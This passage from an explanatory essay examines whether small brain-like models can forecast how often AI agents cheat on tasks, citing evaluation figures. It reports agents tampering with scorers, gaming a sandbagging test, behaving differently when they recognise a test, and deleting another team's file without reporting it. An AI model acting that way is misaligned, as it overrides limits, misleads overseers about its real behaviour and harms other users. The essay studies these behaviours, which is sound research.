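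Herd still reasons from people to AI, so this is a smaller retreat than it may seem. He no longer expects human-like AI to be friendly, but he thinks the causes of human wrongdoing help explain why it would be dangerous. Peer pressure could be one such cause, now that some language models work in teams of agents. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This may not resemble peer pressure in people, though, since copying whatever is in the prompt would also produce this pattern.

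### Small models built by hand

Herd describes his neural networks as more like "animated diagrams for a computational concept" than elaborate simulations. He thought reading and careful thinking were a better use of his time than getting large networks to work. An animated diagram can explain a principle well, but it can't show that the principle will still govern behaviour in a system with thousands of other influences.

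The modellers also chose the parts, such as the separate prediction steps in the plan-choosing model. Training may never produce these parts in a large network, just as it never produced clear gates in many of the small transformers.

Increasing a model's size can remove a failure or make one possible. GPT-4o mini ruined a shared fishery that GPT-4o kept going, so it would have been wrong to predict from the smaller model that the larger one would fail. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model performed at chance in a task where the 70-billion-parameter version learned from delayed rewards. A fault that depends on such learning might never appear in the smaller model, even with more testing.

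A model's size and ability seem to be poor predictors of how often it cheats. AISI found no clear trend with capability in its hacking exercises, and every model it tested attempted to cheat some of the time. It concludes that the rate depends substantially on developers' training techniques, including those meant to make models behave well. The result is evidence against the idea that models cheat simply because they can't do the task, and against the idea that cheating rises steadily as they get better at finding loopholes.

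More specific forecasts generally need a closer match between the two systems. Mineault and colleagues use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. PBWM and a transformer can solve the same memory problem, and both have to select what information to use. This similarity may be enough to forecast that each will sometimes rely on an outdated rule. A forecast that punishment will shut the gates would also need the learning algorithms to match, because it depends on how the gates learn.

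Herd's record suggests that knowledge of the brain is more useful for some forecasts than others. In 2023 he expected developers to turn language models into capable agents by adding memory and planning software. He says he was largely wrong about the speed and order of progress, because the first such systems didn't quickly become useful, but he was right that step-by-step reasoning would become a major focus. Both forecasts were about abilities, so they give little indication of how well his approach predicts AI systems' motivations.

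### Agents that recognise a test

A toy agent has no concept of experimenters. Once its learning has stopped, it follows the same policy in a test as in any other situation that looks the same to it. By contrast, large language models are trained on text about AI tests and can often detect when they are in one. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, reports increased signs that the model detected it was being evaluated.

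A model can recognise a test and still misunderstand it. According to Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game a test for deliberate underperformance run by the evaluation group Apollo Research. In about 70% of the samples concerned, it was completely wrong about what the test measured. A model that misjudges a test may accidentally make itself look worse, so its choices could be misleading in either direction.

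A hypothetical example shows how much a model's ability to recognise tests could matter. Suppose a model cheats on 5% of the tasks it classifies as tests and 40% of the rest. If it classifies 90% of tests correctly, testers will measure a cheating rate of 8.5%. If it also mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests, it will cheat on 36.5% of real tasks. A toy agent with one policy for both tests and real tasks would not show this gap.

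An experimenter could add a crude form of test recognition to a toy world, such as a light that is on whenever cheating brings a penalty. The agent would probably learn to cheat only when the light was off. This would be a fair model of an agent that has learned to respond to a particular sign of being watched. But a language model may recognise a kind of test it has never seen by reasoning from what it has read, which a small reinforcement learner cannot do.

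Cannell's proposal depends on agents never suspecting that their world is a simulation. He would restrict what they can learn, so that they probably lack the concepts needed to suspect it, and keep the judges' ratings from reaching them. This might work for an AI that learns everything inside the simulation, but a language model trained on ordinary text already has those concepts. Developers could train one on censored text, but then they would be testing a different model from the one they release.

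### A hard case

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose. The table gives the average over the scenarios for five of the 20 models.

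| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate and Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that something about how those companies train their models affects the rate. But the developer alone doesn't reliably predict a model's rate, because two Google models differed by almost 55 percentage points.

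A brain model might represent how an agent plans, holds goals and learns from reward, but not what its training rewarded. Such a model would give the same forecast for any two agents with the same architecture. The Google models may differ in architecture, but probably not in ways that such a coarse model could represent. The best single forecast for Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash would be 35.4%, halfway between their rates, and it would miss each by 27.4 points. Even for the two Gemini 4 models, whose reports are dated six days apart, the best single forecast would miss each by 5.3 points.

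A model of architecture alone could have predicted that agents trained with reward would sometimes exploit a faulty check, and this would have been correct for all 20 models. But anyone who knew about the boat-racing agent that kept circling to hit the same targets could have made the same prediction without a brain model.

A small calculation shows why architecture says so little about the rate. In this made-up example, an agent can do a task honestly, which passes a check 60% of the time, or cheat. Passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0. The agent learns the average reward for each option and then chooses by softmax, with a reward sensitivity of 10:

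chance of cheating = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (value of cheating − value of honest work)))

| Cheats that the check catches | Value of cheating | Value of honest work | Chance of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 88% |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 12% |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2% |

The agent has the same architecture and learning rule in every row, and only the quality of the check differs. To predict how often the agent cheats, an experimenter would have to know how often the check caught cheats during training. Outsiders rarely know this about a commercial system, so even a perfect model of how it learns might not let them predict how often it cheats.

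The rate of cheating also depends on the situation. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives AISI's figures for 475 runs of each model. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, and these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Yet Forkast reports that METR, another evaluation group, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated. So a forecast that one model will cheat more than another has to specify the test.

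The effect of instructions also varies between models. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested instructions not to cheat on 22 models doing hacking exercises. The strictest wording cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but instructions increased cheating in four models.

These rates don't show why an agent cheated. In one of Gray Swan's runs, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. It may have wanted a good score, or it may have been careless. The devaluation test from the rat experiments could help distinguish these explanations, even if brain research can't predict the result. An experimenter would convince the agent that nobody will score the task this time, then see whether it still deletes the file. If it does, the score was probably not the reason.

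### When a forecast would be warranted

A small model can predict how a large one will behave only if the two share a mechanism and training rewards and punishes similar things in both. The effect should also persist across several model sizes, and the researcher should record the prediction before running the large model. Brown and Young's work on sequences of goals is a useful starting point because their simple model of animal learning predicted the preferences of networks with millions of parameters, though those networks were still tiny compared with a frontier language model.

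Suppose a researcher wants to extend a finding from a simple brain model to a language-model agent that chooses suppliers. Training first rewards the agent for choosing suppliers that are local and family-run, and later for choosing ones that are local and newly founded. In the simple model, being local accounts for most of the expected reward by the end of training, so being newly founded gains less value than being family-run did. The model therefore predicts that if the agent is offered two distant suppliers, one family-run and one new, it will choose the family-run one, even though being family-run has brought it no reward since the first stage.

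The same mechanism may operate in a language model, because many training methods strengthen a choice only to the extent that it does better than the model's usual choices, so learning slows once success becomes routine. The researcher could test this by training other copies whose second stage rewards distant, newly founded suppliers, so that the two stages have nothing in common. The simple model predicts that being newly founded would then gain as much value as being family-run. If the preference for family-run suppliers stayed just as strong, the forecast would have been correct for a reason other than this mechanism.

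The preference could also come from text, because a language model may have read many approving descriptions of family businesses. To rule this out, the researcher could train half the copies with the two stages in reverse order, and expect those copies to prefer new suppliers. Three model sizes, with one copy for each order, would give six results. If each were a coin toss, the chance of all six matching the forecast would be 1 in 64. If the preference came from text, only about three would match, because reversing the stages would not change it. Training several copies of each kind would be better, since one copy may not be typical.

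Even six correct results would apply only to systems under similar training pressure. If a developer also trained the agent on written rules about choosing suppliers, the small model wouldn't represent the influence of those rules. The researcher would have to add that influence to the model or limit the forecast to agents trained without such rules.

Recording the forecast in advance matters because a flexible theory can usually explain a result afterwards. Redish's prediction about blocking tested his addiction model because it could fail, and with cocaine it did. Vaid registered the plans for all 17 team experiments beforehand, which shows that registration is practical even with more than 20,000 agents. A registered plan commits the researcher to a method, but a forecast must also state the expected result. Here that would mean writing down which supplier each copy will prefer, and that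 the preference will vanish when the two stages share nothing.

The researcher should also record how strong they expect the preference to be at each size. If all six copies chose as predicted but the preference weakened steadily from the smallest model to the largest, the results would be a poor basis for a forecast about an even larger model.
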